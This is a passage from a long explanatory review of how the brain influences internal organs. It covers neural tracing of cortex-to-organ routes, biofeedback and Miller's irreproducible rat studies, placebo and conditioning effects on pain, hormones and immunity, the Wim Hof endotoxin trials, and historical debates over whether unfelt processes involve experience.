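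The cortex can also slow the heart. Xu (2026), in *A prefrontal cortex-hypothalamus circuit for heart rate control in non-human primates*, found that stimulating a small part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys quickly lowered their heart rate, and that silencing it raised the rate. The signals travelled largely through the lateral hypothalamus. Stimulating the hypothalamus itself had a faster and stronger effect, and only the effect of stimulating the cortex depended on the monkey's state.

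### Tracing the routes with a virus

The neuroscientist Peter Strick and his colleagues trace these routes with rabies virus, which spreads from neuron to neuron in the opposite direction to the signals. They inject it into an organ, wait, and then look for infected neurons in the brain. The longer they wait, the further the virus spreads along the chain of neurons.

Levinthal and Strick (2020), in *Multiple areas of the cerebral cortex influence the stomach*, injected a virus into the stomachs of rats. After about 90 hours, the virus had reached the cortex through the vagus, the parasympathetic route. To isolate the sympathetic route, they cut the vagus in other rats and waited about 115 hours. In three rats with a cut vagus that they examined after 100 hours, the virus had not yet reached the cortex, so in the first group it must have travelled through the vagus. Each main group contained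 only four rats.

The table also includes results for the adrenal medulla from *Calling an Illness “Psychosomatic” Doesn’t Mean It’s Imaginary*, a Scientific American article by members of Strick's team.

| Organ and route | Where the infected cortical neurons were |
|---|---|
| Rat stomach, parasympathetic | Insula 81%, medial prefrontal cortex 13% |
| Rat stomach, sympathetic | Primary motor cortex 62%, primary touch cortex 15%, secondary motor cortex 8% |
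| Rat adrenal medulla | About 93% in the same three motor and touch areas |
| Monkey adrenal medulla | About 53% in motor areas, 35% in areas for cognition and emotion |

These percentages count neurons and do not measure how strongly each area affects the organ. Still, the large share in motor areas surprised the researchers, who had expected the cingulate cortex and insula to dominate in monkeys, Levinthal told the University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute. Instead, the adrenal gland's representation in the cortex "looks like a muscle" and lies mostly where the motor areas represent the trunk. According to the abstract that Bownds (2020) reposted in *The Mind-Body problem*, all seven motor areas of the monkey's frontal lobe contribute.

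Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues found a possible human counterpart in 2023. In *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, they report that three regions on each side of the motor cortex interrupt the map of the body that textbooks show as continuous from foot to face. The regions lie between and beside the areas for the foot, hand and mouth. They became active when people planned coordinated movements of hands and feet, and when they tensed the abdomen or raised their eyebrows. Their activity also rose and fell with that of a network involved in action, arousal and pain.

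Gordon and colleagues saw the pattern in all seven adults they had scanned most intensively, for 3 to 30 hours each at rest, and in averages from about 50,000 people. But they measured brain activity but not the organs, so the idea that these regions prepare the heart and glands for action still depends mainly on the monkey tracing.

The length of the route from brain to stomach does not explain why people cannot command their stomachs. Levinthal and Strick point out that three neurons in a row connect a rat's insula to its stomach, and three also connect its motor cortex to its skeletal muscles. One possible obstacle is a lack of feedback. A baby can see and feel its hand move and gradually learn how to move it, but it gets little comparable information about its stomach. If lack of feedback is the main problem, people should be able to gain control with the help of a display or reward that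 tracks the organ.

### Imagined light

The pupils respond to imagination, even though most people cannot change their size at will. In 2014 the psychologists Bruno Laeng and Unni Sulutvedt asked volunteers to look at bright or dark shapes and then imagine them while facing a plain grey screen. The volunteers' pupils were smaller when they imagined bright shapes than dark ones, and smaller when they imagined a sunny sky than a dark room. They could not narrow their pupils just by trying to.

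Mental effort also widens the pupils, so it might have mimicked the effect of imagining darkness. Laeng and Sulutvedt varied the shapes' complexity separately from their brightness and found that complex shapes widened the pupils whether they were bright or dark. Lachlan Kay and colleagues later provided another control by testing 18 people with aphantasia, who say they cannot form mental pictures. The participants' pupils responded to real light and to mental effort, but showed no sign of responding to imagined light.

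Imagining light probably affects the pupils through some of the visual circuits that respond to real light. The person chooses what to picture, and the pupils then change automatically. Pupils also narrow when the eyes turn inwards to focus on something close, so most people can shrink theirs by looking at the tip of their nose.

### Slow breathing

Breathing gives people another way to influence the heart. The heart speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, because the vagus nerve restrains it less while the lungs fill. Breathing also makes blood pressure rise and fall, and the pressure reflex responds by changing the heart rate.

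The reflex takes about five seconds to have its full effect on pressure. At ordinary breathing rates its corrections are out of step with the breath, but at one particular rate they add to the swing that breathing causes:

breaths per minute = 60 / (2 × delay) = 60 / (2 × 5) = 6

When someone takes about six breaths a minute, their heart rate swings up and down much more than usual, although its average may hardly change. Researchers often treat these swings, called heart rate variability, as a sign of health or calm. During slow breathing, the swings mainly reflect the breathing, so they are poor evidence that the person has gained control of the heart itself.

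In 2005 Joseph, Bernardi and colleagues tested how slow breathing affects blood pressure in 20 people with hypertension. Taking six breaths a minute lowered their systolic pressure (the peak during each heartbeat) from 150 to 141 mmHg, but a controlled 15 breaths a minute also lowered it, to 143. Most of the fall may therefore have come from sitting still and following a rhythm rather than from breathing slowly. Only the slow rate significantly lowered diastolic pressure (the minimum between beats) and made the pressure reflex more sensitive. These changes were measured during a short session, so they do not show a lasting benefit.

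### Miller and DiCara's paralysed rats

In the 1960s, most learning theorists thought that rewards could train skeletal muscles but not organs. They thought organs could be conditioned only as in Pavlov's experiments, where dogs came to salivate at a signal that food was coming. Miller disagreed. He and Alfredo Carmona gave one group of thirsty dogs water for salivating more and another group water for salivating less, and each group's salivation changed in the rewarded direction. But the two groups also adopted different postures, so the rewards might have trained the dogs' posture, which in turn changed their salivation.

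To rule this out, Miller's laboratory paralysed rats with curare, which blocks the skeletal muscles, and kept them alive on a ventilator. The reward was a pulse of current to a part of the brain that rats will work to stimulate. In 1967 Miller and Leo DiCara reported that rats could learn to raise or lower their heart rate by about 20%. They later reported that rats could learn to widen the blood vessels in one ear more than in the other, which a general change in arousal could hardly explain. The Society for Neuroscience's *Neal Elgar Miller* reports twenty such papers between 1966 and 1974, including ones on blood pressure, urine output and contractions of the stomach, colon and uterus.

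Other laboratories also reported success at first. Then the effects in Miller's laboratory shrank, and eventually he and Barry Dworkin could not reproduce them. They tested 2,040 rats in a long series of small experiments but never found out why. Miller publicised the failure himself and concluded that "visceral learning remains an open question".

A failure on that scale makes the original results very hard to trust, but it does not prove that organs cannot learn from reward. Paralysis is a strange condition for testing learning, because curare can interfere with the vagus nerve's effect on the heart, and the ventilator's settings change the carbon dioxide in the blood, which also affects the heart.

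### Why muscles and breathing matter

Tensing a leg, holding one's breath or sitting very still can change the heart rate, often without an observer noticing. An experiment that records only the heart therefore cannot show whether the subject has learned to control the heart itself or a muscle that affects it.

Even complete paralysis would not have settled the question, because a paralysed animal's brain can still send commands to its muscles. The Australian physiologists who paralysed one another to study air hunger also tried to contract their muscles while paralysed. They could not move, but their heart rate and blood pressure rose, more so the harder they tried. A paralysed rat could likewise have earned its reward by trying to run. Strick's tracing makes this more plausible, since the motor areas that prepare a movement also connect to the adrenal gland.

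A better test would record muscle activity and fix the rate and depth of breathing. It would also compare attempts to change the heart rate with attempts to move.

### Biofeedback in people and rats

Miller next worked with people paralysed by gunshot wounds to the spinal cord, whose blood pressure was so low that they fainted when they sat up. He showed them amplified readings of their own heart rate and blood pressure, a technique called biofeedback. At first they raised their pressure by thinking emotional thoughts, often sexual ones. With practice they learned to do it "directly", according to Coons, and some could sit up long enough to go to plays and ball games.

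These patients are the most interesting human evidence that an indirect influence can develop into something like direct control. Miller and Bernard Brucker argued that the ability apparently did not depend on skeletal muscles. However, the injury had cut the usual sympathetic route from the brain to the blood vessels, so it is unclear how the patients did it. They may have used the vagus nerve or hormones, but subtle changes in breathing could also explain the effect. The patients felt that they no longer needed a thought or a trick, but this does not settle the question, because people often stop noticing the steps of a practised skill.

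Healthy people can change their heart rate by tensing up or thinking of something exciting, so a biofeedback study has to compare how well they do it with and without the display. *Brain-heart interplay modulation during biofeedback* describes such a study, in which 45 students tried to raise and lower their heart rate under both conditions.

In *Top-down brain circuits for operant bradycardia* (2024), Yoshimoto, Morikawa and colleagues returned to rats, but left them awake and free to move. Every two seconds, pulses to the part of the cortex that receives touch from the whiskers signalled the rat's heart rate. Pulses on the right meant the rate was too high, and pulses on the left meant it was falling. When the rate dropped 15% below its starting level, the rat received a rewarding pulse elsewhere in the brain. After ten rewards, the target moved lower.

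All 17 rats began to lower their heart rate within half an hour. After five days of three-hour sessions, the average had fallen 46%, from 428 to 231 beats a minute. The rewarding pulses alone caused no apparent change. Yoshimoto and colleagues then traced a route from the anterior cingulate cortex through the thalamus and hypothalamus to the nucleus ambiguus. Silencing the connection from the cingulate cortex to the thalamus prevented the slowing, and rhythmic stimulation of the same connection slowed the heart without training.

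This is much stronger evidence than Miller's for a route that the cortex can learn to use. But the rats could move, so part of the fall in heart rate may have come from lying still and breathing more slowly. Jhang, Park and colleagues (2024) found that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of mice slow breathing through a different pathway, so activity in this region could affect the heart and the breath together. The heart rate also stayed slow for at least ten days after training, whereas control in the ordinary sense would mean being able to slow the heart and speed it up again as needed.

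### Pupils and goosebumps on command

A few people seem able to control organs that others cannot. In 2021 Lisa Eberhardt, Christoph Strauch and colleagues described a 23-year-old student, D.W., who could widen and narrow his pupils at will. He had first done it by shifting his focus, but said he now only had to concentrate on his eyes. The researchers checked whether he was using indirect methods. He could narrow his pupils further even when already focusing as close as he could, and they found no sign in measurements of his skin's sweating that he was widening them by exciting himself.

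D.W. said that narrowing his pupils felt like gripping or tensing something. Morsella predicted that people who learned to suppress their pupil reflex to get food would still not feel their pupils move. One man's description is weak evidence against this, since he may have been feeling the muscles around his eyes, but his ability makes the prediction easier to test than it once seemed.

Some people can also give themselves goosebumps. Tiny smooth muscles under sympathetic control raise the hairs, usually in response to cold, fear or music. In 2018 James Heathers and colleagues collected descriptions from 32 people who said they could do it deliberately. Earlier research had covered only three. Most of the 32 said they felt emotions such as awe at the same time, so some may be quickly calling up an emotion. The study relied on self-reports, but Kenji Katahira and colleagues later filmed the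 skin of people with this ability and confirmed that the hairs rose.

### The kind of control people have over each organ

| Organ | Direct command | Indirect influence | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing muscles | Yes, within limits | Yes, through emotion and exertion | Yes, as in singing |
| Heart | No good evidence | Yes, through imagery, effort and breathing | Likely in rats, but perhaps partly through stillness or breathing |
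| Blood pressure | No good evidence | Yes, through effort and breathing | Reports from patients with spinal injuries, by an unknown route |
| Pupils | Good evidence in one man | Yes, through imagined light and close focus | Probably in the same man |
| Stomach and gut wall | No good evidence | Likely, through emotion | Only for nearby skeletal muscles |
| Goosebumps | Possible in a few people | Yes, through music and emotion | Unknown |

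People can directly control the muscles that move air in and out of the lungs, but not the smooth muscle within the lungs, and they cannot hold their breath indefinitely. Because the breathing muscles receive both voluntary and automatic signals, breathing is an unusually useful way to influence the heart.

Control of the gut is easy to overestimate because so many skeletal muscles surround it. Livovsky and Azpiroz describe an experiment in which healthy people learned to push out their abdomens by contracting the diaphragm. When they did this during a large meal, they felt more bloated and less comfortable. They had changed how their gut felt without controlling the gut itself. Toilet training also depends heavily on skeletal muscle, though Miller liked to cite it as proof that everyone learns to control an autonomic organ.

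## How expectation and learning change hormones, pain and immunity

Someone who gets an injection of salt water but believes it is a painkiller often feels less pain afterwards. This is called a placebo effect. When an inert treatment makes someone feel worse, the effect is called a nocebo effect. A belief about an injection can change the body without the person directly willing the change, much as imagining a skidding car can speed up the heart. The body may also respond because of what earlier injections contained, whatever the person believes about this one.

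Researchers therefore distinguish expectation from conditioning. Expectation is a conscious belief about what will happen, often based on what a doctor or experimenter has said. In conditioning, a neutral cue, such as a taste or the prick of a needle, repeatedly accompanies something that changes the body, until the cue alone produces part of the change. The two are hard to tell apart because a person who has had two effective injections usually expects the third to work too.

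### Benedetti's experiments

In 2003 the neuroscientist Fabrizio Benedetti and colleagues separated expectation from learning by conditioning people with a drug and then telling some of them to expect the opposite of its effect. They measured pain, movement and two hormones.

The researchers caused pain by draining the blood from the volunteer's forearm, inflating a cuff around the upper arm and having the volunteer squeeze a spring 12 times. The pain builds quickly and usually becomes unbearable after 13–14 minutes, when the volunteer stops a timer. For conditioning, the researchers used ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller.

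| Volunteers | Injections on two earlier days | What the researchers said about the salt water | Time until the pain was unbearable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | None | No injection | Unchanged over four days |
| 12 | None | It is a powerful painkiller | Longer |
| 12 | None | It increases pain | Shorter |
| 11 | Ketorolac | It is ketorolac | Longer, and by more than with the suggestion alone |
| 11 | Ketorolac | It increases pain | Shorter than without treatment |

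The last group matters most because the salt water made their pain harder to bear. If conditioning alone had determined their response, the salt water should have relieved the pain.

The movement test involved ten patients with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in their brains to help them move. Doctors had switched off each patient's stimulator many times to adjust it, which had slowed the patient's hand movements. During the experiment the stimulation never changed. Half an hour after the researchers said they were turning it off, the patients moved their hands more slowly. When the researchers said they were turning it up, the patients did not slow down, but they did not speed up significantly either. This test separates expectation from conditioning less well than the pain test does. The patients had often heard that the stimulator was going off just before they slowed down, so they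 could have learned to respond to the announcement itself.

To study hormones, the researchers gave some volunteers sumatriptan, a migraine drug that raises growth hormone and lowers the stress hormone cortisol. These volunteers noticed no effect. Of the 95 participants, 41 received sumatriptan on two days and salt water on the third, 39 received only salt water, and 15 had no injections. The researchers told each person who received salt water that one of the hormones would rise or fall, and measured that hormone for 75 minutes.

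| Earlier injections | Suggestion | Growth hormone | Cortisol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It will rise | No change | No change |
| None | It will fall | No change | No change |
| Sumatriptan | It will rise | Rose | Fell |
| Sumatriptan | It will fall | Rose | Fell |

Growth hormone was higher 15 minutes after the salt water, and cortisol was lower from 45 minutes onward. The suggestion did not alter the direction of either change.

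Benedetti and colleagues concluded that expectation affects conscious processes, such as pain and movement, while conditioning affects unconscious ones, such as hormone release. They thought ketorolac had influenced later pain only by strengthening people's expectations. If they are right, the processes that a belief can change are roughly the ones people feel.

Each hormone condition had only 9–11 people. Nobody received salt water on all three days, so some of the fall in cortisol might have come from getting used to injections, though this would hardly explain the rise in growth hormone. The researchers also did not ask people what they expected. Volunteers can easily imagine more pain, but few people know what a rise in growth hormone would feel like, so the suggestion may not have given them much to expect.

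### Conditioned pain and expected stress

Later experiments suggest that pain can be conditioned without verbal suggestion. In *Classical conditioning without verbal suggestions elicits placebo analgesia and nocebo hyperalgesia* (2017), Bąbel, Bajcar and colleagues gave 42 volunteers electric shocks, each after an orange or a blue light, without telling them that the colours meant anything. One colour came before weaker shocks for some people and before stronger shocks for others. The colours later changed how much a shock hurt, even when its strength was the same.

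*Nocebo hyperalgesia can be induced by classical conditioning without involvement of expectancy* compared this hidden procedure with an open one. A colour increased pain only in people who had received no explanation of it, and the researchers found no sign that expectation or fear was responsible. This is odd, since an explanation should have made people expect more pain. As in the studies of fear learning, some participants may also have partly noticed the pattern without the researchers detecting it.

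Benedetti's earlier work also complicates his division. Amanzio and Benedetti (1999), in *Neuropharmacological Dissection of Placebo Analgesia*, found that naloxone, which blocks opioids, completely removed the pain relief produced by expectation alone. This makes it unlikely that people who expected a painkiller had simply decided to hold out longer. Naloxone did not remove the relief that volunteers had learned from ketorolac without any suggestion, but it did remove relief learned from morphine, so the body had evidently learned something specific to each drug.

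Expectation can also change hormones. In a later study from Benedetti's laboratory, *The biochemical and neuroendocrine bases of the hyperalgesic nocebo effect* (2006), volunteers who expected an inert treatment to increase their pain felt more pain and had more cortisol in their blood. The sedative diazepam reduced both effects. The drug proglumide blocked the extra pain but left the cortisol high, so the hormone probably rose because people were anxious rather than because they hurt more.

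Telling people that their cortisol would rise had no effect on it, but telling them that they would suffer raised it. Similarly, imagining danger can speed up the heart, while willing it to beat faster usually does not. An expectation seems able to change a process we don't feel if it arouses an emotion that already affects that process.

### Preparing to digest

The digestive organs start to prepare for a meal before food reaches the stomach. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov showed this in dogs by making an opening in the oesophagus, so that the food they swallowed fell out. Their stomachs still secreted gastric juice, but no longer did so after he cut the vagus nerve. In people, the sight, smell and taste of food increase saliva and stomach acid, and the pancreas may release a little insulin before blood glucose rises.

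Thinking about food can make the stomach secrete more acid. In 1986 Mark Feldman and Charles Richardson asked healthy people to talk about appetising food for half an hour without seeing, smelling or tasting any. This raised their acid secretion by well over half as much as chewing food and spitting it out did. The participants were conscious of the conversation, but they did not decide to secrete acid and probably did not feel it happen. Most of the link between a particular food and the stomach's response must be learned, because people are not born recognising particular foods. Consciously recalling a cue can therefore start a conditioned response.

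The psychologist Alia Crum and her colleagues tested whether beliefs about a meal also affect levels of the hunger hormone ghrelin. In 2011 they gave 46 people the same 380-calorie milkshake twice, labelled once as an indulgent shake with 620 calories and once as a sensible one with 140. Ghrelin fell more steeply after the "indulgent" shake, as it might after a larger meal.

One strength of the design was that each person drank both shakes and so served as their own comparison. But the researchers took only three blood samples per visit, and because they gave neither shake a neutral or accurate label, it is unclear which label altered the response. The labels also differed in more than calories, since one described a luxury and the other emphasized restraint. A person who looks forward to a treat may salivate more, drink differently or feel more excited, and any of these could affect ghrelin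 without a belief about calories acting directly on the stomach. The researchers did not show that people ate less later, so the result is no basis for a diet.

### A learned drop in immune activity

Experimenters discovered in the 1970s that rats can learn an immune response. *Pharmacological conditioning for juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes how they paired saccharin-sweetened water with cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Later, the sweetened water alone suppressed the rats' immune systems.

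In *Placebo Effects on the Immune Response in Humans* (2012), Albring, Wendt and colleagues did something similar with healthy men. They paired cyclosporin A, which doctors give to prevent transplant rejection, with an unusual cue, green strawberry milk flavoured with lavender. In the first experiment, 17 men took the drug with the drink four times over three days, while 15 others had the drink with inert capsules. Five days later, both groups had the drink four more times, with inert capsules.

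The researchers then took blood, stimulated the immune cells in a dish and measured interleukin-2, a protein that helps certain immune cells multiply. The conditioned men's cells produced less of it. The researchers had told everyone that they had a 50% chance of getting the drug, so different instructions can't explain the result. But the men who had taken the drug might have noticed some effect and formed a stronger expectation.

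Another experiment tested expectation directly. Thirty-three men took inert capsules after hearing that the chance of getting cyclosporin was 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Interleukin-2 did not change significantly in any group. Each group contained only eight or nine men, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. But the size of the conditioned effect can be estimated from the statistics for the first experiment:

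d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 3.9 × √(1/17 + 1/15) ≈ 1.4

Here d is the difference between the groups divided by the variation within them. An expectation effect as large as 1.4 would probably have shown up even in such small groups.

Conditioning has limits too. When ten other men had the drink only once after the training, their interleukin-2 did not fall. Repeatedly giving the drink without the drug would eventually weaken the response, as with other conditioned responses. Animal experiments suggest that the learned response depends on the insula, amygdala and hypothalamus, and reaches the spleen through sympathetic nerves.

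Belief and conditioning can have different effects in the same illness. Albring and colleagues describe a study of people with a dust-mite allergy who had learned to associate a drink with an antihistamine. Those who later took an inert pill with water reported milder symptoms and had smaller skin reactions. Only those who tasted the original drink also showed less activity in their basophils, immune cells involved in allergic reactions. The smaller skin reactions suggest that expectation, or the routine of taking a pill, can affect the body as well as the symptoms people report.

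People can also feel better even though the affected organ has not improved. In a 2011 trial with 39 asthma patients, an inert inhaler relieved symptoms about as much as a real one. The real inhaler increased the amount of air patients could blow out in one second by 20%, while the inert one increased it by 7%, the same as no treatment. An earlier study found that an inert inhaler made the airways less reactive, so the evidence on asthma is mixed. A patient who relied on symptoms alone could miss a dangerous narrowing of the airways.

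Less interleukin-2 in a dish is a laboratory marker, not a health benefit, and weaker immunity may even be a disadvantage for a healthy person. In animals with autoimmune disease or transplanted organs, learned suppression has slowed illness and reduced deaths. *Pharmacological conditioning for juvenile idiopathic arthritis* proposes using the method to lower the dose of methotrexate, which many children tolerate badly. This would require trials that measure the disease itself.

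### Breathing before an endotoxin injection

Wim Hof, a Dutchman known for enduring extreme cold, developed a training programme that combines breathing exercises, meditation and exposure to cold. In *Voluntary activation of the sympathetic nervous system* (2014), Kox, van Eijk and colleagues tested whether the programme could change the immune response. They randomly assigned healthy men to training or no training, then injected 12 from each group with endotoxin, a component of bacteria that causes fever and flu-like symptoms for a few hours.

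The trained men began their breathing exercises half an hour before the injection and continued for two and a half hours after it. They breathed hard for several minutes, then held their breath for several more. Hard breathing removes carbon dioxide, which delays air hunger, so they could hold their breath until their blood oxygen saturation briefly fell to about 50%. (For the same reason, a swimmer who does the exercise can pass out without warning.)

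An hour before the injection, adrenaline averaged 1.02 nanomoles per litre in the trained men and 0.35 in the others. Just before the injection, the trained men's average had risen to 2.08. After the injection, they had about half as much of three proteins that promote inflammation as the other men, and almost three times as much interleukin-10, which restrains it. Their symptoms were 56% milder at the worst point.

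Kox and colleagues conclude that people can voluntarily influence the sympathetic nervous system and immunity, but the influence was indirect. Nothing in the trial suggests that the men could control their immune cells directly. They controlled their breathing muscles, the breathing changed their blood chemistry, and adrenaline rose. In an earlier experiment, an infusion of adrenaline before endotoxin also increased interleukin-10 and reduced inflammation, without any breathing exercise.

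A follow-up, *The Effects of Cold Exposure Training and a Breathing Exercise* (2022), supports this explanation. Its 48 participants trained in cold exposure, the breathing exercise, both or neither before receiving endotoxin. Cold training alone had no relevant effect on inflammation, but the breathing exercise reduced it, and the combination reduced it most. In a separate group of 40 men, neither longer training nor having Hof as the trainer increased the adrenaline rise from the breathing exercise.

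Expectation may have affected the men's symptoms more than their adrenaline or immune proteins. Van Middendorp, Kox and colleagues (2015) found in *The role of outcome expectancies for a training program* that, among the 12 trained men, those who most expected the training to help reported milder symptoms but did not have significantly different levels of adrenaline or immune proteins. More optimistic men had more adrenaline and interleukin-10, perhaps because they did the exercises more vigorously. However, with 18 correlations tested on 12 people, about one would be expected to reach significance by chance.

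It is less clear whether the Wim Hof method helps patients. *An add-on training program involving breathing exercises, cold exposure, and meditation* (Buijze, De Jong and colleagues, 2019) reported less inflammation and disease activity in people with axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, but it was only a proof-of-concept trial. *The effect of breathing exercises and mindset with or without cold exposure* (2026) tested the method on 62 people with spinal cord injuries. The method did not improve their mental health, the main outcome. People whose training included cold said that pain interfered less with their daily lives, and their fasting glucose was 6% lower than with usual care. According to BioTechniques' *Does the Wim Hof Method really work?*, a review of eight trials found serious concerns about bias in seven, partly because participants know whether they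 have been exposed to cold.

### Faces that look infectious

Seeing someone who looks ill may also alter the immune system. In *Neural anticipation of virtual infection triggers an immune response*, Trabanelli (2025) reports experiments in which people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched human figures approach. Some figures had visible signs of infection, while others looked neutral or frightened. About 250 people took part across the experiments, according to the University of Geneva's *Virtual reality can trigger an immune response in humans*.

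The infectious figures changed activity in brain areas that monitor the space around the body and in a network that responds to important events. They also changed the number and activity of innate lymphoid cells, which help start an immune response. Scientific American's *The Brain Fires Up Immune Cells When Sick People Are Nearby* reports that these cells made up a larger share of blood samples from people who met the infectious figures than from those who met the control figures, and that the change resembled the one after a flu vaccine.

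The participants knew they were looking at computer graphics, so the response did not require them to believe they could catch anything. But they consciously saw the faces and may have felt disgust or unease. Changes in the connections between the hypothalamus and other brain regions suggest that stress hormones carried the signal. These hormones can move immune cells between the blood and other tissues, which would change the cells' share of a blood sample even if the body made no more of them. The study therefore separates a specific preparation for infection from a response to something unpleasant less completely than its title suggests.

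Earlier studies had similar difficulties. Trabanelli, Akselrod and colleagues (2026), in *Addendum*, acknowledge a 2010 experiment in which pictures of sick people strengthened the response of blood samples to a later immune challenge. But in several studies that measured immune markers in saliva, control pictures or videos produced much the same changes as infection-related ones. Nobody knows whether the response in the virtual-reality experiments would have protected the participants, because none of them were exposed to a real germ afterwards.

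### Positive expectation and a vaccine

A 2026 trial led by Nitzan Lubianiker tested whether people could strengthen their response to a vaccine by training the brain's reward system. The researchers randomly assigned 85 healthy adults to three groups, according to The Mental Elf's *Can positive expectations tune the immune system?* In one group, 34 people received feedback from a brain scanner while they tried to increase activity in reward regions, including the ventral tegmental area, which releases dopamine. Another 34 trained different regions, and 17 had no training. Those who trained chose their own mental strategies, such as recalling a trip. All 85 then received a hepatitis B vaccine.

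The more people raised activity in the ventral tegmental area, the more their antibodies tended to increase. The correlation was 0.31 among 60 people, so the brain measure accounted for about 10% of the variation in that increase. Those who kept the activity high tended to imagine something good about to happen. But average antibody levels did not differ significantly between the three groups.

The missing group difference matters because the researchers randomised people to types of training, not to how well they succeeded. People who could raise the activity might also have been healthier, better rested or less stressed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Positive Thinking Might Boost Your Immune System's Responses to Vaccines*, co-author Talma Hendler told the Guardian that learning to recruit the reward system increases the effectiveness of immunisation "in what seems to be a causal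 manner", but the trial does not support that wording.

Tel Aviv University's *Israeli Breakthrough* describes the association as specific to the ventral tegmental area, which is also doubtful. Antibodies correlated with activity there at 0.31 and with activity in the nucleus accumbens, another reward region, at 0.19. The second correlation was not significant, but with so few people the two are not reliably different.

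If positive expectation did help, it might have done so through signals from the reward system to the immune system that people do not feel, as earlier animal experiments suggest. It might also have calmed people and so changed their stress hormones. Nature Asia's *Brain training may help boost the immune system* (2026) points out that the researchers measured only antibodies and did not design the trial to test how well the vaccine protects people.

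## Whether unfelt processes are truly unconscious, and whether feeling does anything

Anyone who asks why people feel hunger but not blood pressure assumes that a process is not felt at all if the person cannot report it, and that evolution favoured feeling because it does something useful. Physiologists and philosophers have disputed both assumptions since the nineteenth century.

### Reasons for reporting nothing

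Someone who reports no feeling may have had none, or may have had one that they paid no attention to, forgot or couldn't express.

| Why there is no report | Example | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The person did not attend | The filmgoer's full bladder | Interrupting people at random and asking at once |
| The person forgot | A dream | Asking sooner, or agreeing on a signal beforehand |
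| The person or animal cannot report | A newborn baby | Choices, learning, and brain activity like that of adults who report a feeling |
| There was no feeling | Probably the pupil reflex | Noticing nothing even while attending to it |

James pointed out that people overlook many of their own sensations. Without training they cannot tell which eye an image falls on, and someone can be blind in one eye for years without knowing it. When training makes people notice a sensation, it is unclear whether they had it all along or attention created it. Interrupting the filmgoer to ask about their bladder raises the same problem, because the question directs their attention to it.

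People can forget an experience very quickly. Halligan and Oakley (2021), in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*, quote Marc Jeannerod's example of people who leave home and immediately wonder whether they locked the door. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, cite two studies that woke people repeatedly during the night. People described a dream after 45% of awakenings in one study and 34% in the other. After another 33% and 39%, they reported a white dream, meaning they believed they had dreamed but could recall no content. So in roughly half of the cases where people believed they had experienced something, they had already lost the content.

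Inattention and forgetting can't plausibly explain why people don't feel their blood pressure, because a patient can concentrate on it while a cuff shows that it is high and still notice nothing. So either nothing feels the pressure, or something other than the person does.

### Frogs without brains

The spinal cord or the gut might have experiences that the person does not share. The person's report of feeling nothing would then be poor evidence against those experiences, because the brain controls speech and may have no access to them. Nineteenth-century physiologists debated this possibility using experiments on frogs.

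In *Experiments in Reference to Section II. of a Paper* (1858), Paton describes removing a frog's entire brain and waiting for the effects of the operation to subside. When he then touched one side of its lower back with a needle, the frog raised the hind foot on that side and wiped the spot. Headless frogs could also vary their movements. In *On Reflex Motions*, an experimenter irritated such a frog's front paws three times. The frog drew them back, then drew them back further, and finally hid them under its belly and lay down.

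In the best-known experiment, from 1853, Eduard Pflüger put acid on a headless frog's thigh, and the frog wiped it off with the foot on that side. He then cut off that foot and applied acid again. The frog moved the stump uselessly, then used its other foot. Pflüger thought a mere mechanism would have kept moving the stump, and concluded that the spinal cord feels and chooses.

The philosopher Hermann Lotze replied that the movements showed past intelligence, not present feeling. He argued that the frog had learned to remove irritants while it still had its brain, and that this learning had left lasting traces in the spinal cord. His explanation is a little strained for a frog that had never lost a foot before, but a simpler one also requires no feeling. *On Reflex Motions* notes that a reflex spreads to more of the body as the stimulus gets stronger. Acid that stays on the skin keeps stimulating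 the nerves, so the reflex could eventually spread to the other leg.

An earlier physiologist, Alfred Volkmann, had also concluded that headless frogs were aware and made choices. The reviewer in *Anatomy and Physiology* objected that each segment of the cord would then have to feel and will separately, so one could divide a human being into as many individuals as there are pairs of spinal nerves. This would be very strange but not impossible, and it may not follow, since feeling might require several connected segments.

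Some results counted against Pflüger more directly. *Memoirs on the Nervous System*, an 1838 review, describes a salamander with a severed spinal cord that did not move when an experimenter cut off its hind leg. Yet headless frogs struggled violently against much milder irritation. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz reported that a brainless frog sat still in slowly heated water until it died, whereas a frog with its brain tried to escape. These reactions depended more on the kind of stimulus than on how much harm it did, which suggests that they were triggered by particular stimuli rather than by suffering. But an injured cord may also feel something without being able to produce a movement that shows it.

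Pierre Flourens had already studied the question by removing parts of animals' brains. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* describes his conclusion that other parts of the nervous system can process a stimulus, but the cerebral lobes are needed to feel it. His animals became drowsy and stopped moving spontaneously, but the same would happen if they still felt things and could no longer start an action.

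James explained that the argument over frogs never ended because Huxley and George Henry Lewes reasoned from different cases, and sensible behaviour alone cannot show which of them was right. Huxley began with the frog's spinal cord, which acts sensibly and probably without feeling, and concluded that feeling contributes nothing to sensible action in people either. Lewes began with the human brain, which seems to act sensibly because of feeling, and concluded that the cord must feel too.

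Behaviour that only some nervous systems can produce would be more informative. Fitch and colleagues describe two proposals from the 2025 Royal Society journal issue they edited. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg look for open-ended learning that combines several senses, memory and value. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch look for flexible trade-offs, such as a hermit crab's decision whether to fight for a better shell. The spinal cord can learn a little. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues reported that rats with a severed cord learned to keep a hind leg raised when lowering it brought a shock, but this is far from open-ended learning. The gut's reflexes show even less sign of it. There is therefore little reason to think that the spinal cord or the gut feels anything, although failing such a test does not prove that an organ has no experience.

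Even if the spinal cord did feel something, that would not explain why a person feels hunger but not blood pressure. The question would become why only some of the experiences in a body belong to the person.

### A hemisphere cut off from the world

Isolated cortex is a more serious candidate for hidden experience. In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini discussed possible "islands of awareness", conscious brain tissue that receives no sensory input and controls no movement. Surgeons may create such islands when they treat severe epilepsy by hemispherotomy, which disconnects a diseased hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient stays conscious and can talk using the other hemisphere, but cannot report on the isolated one.

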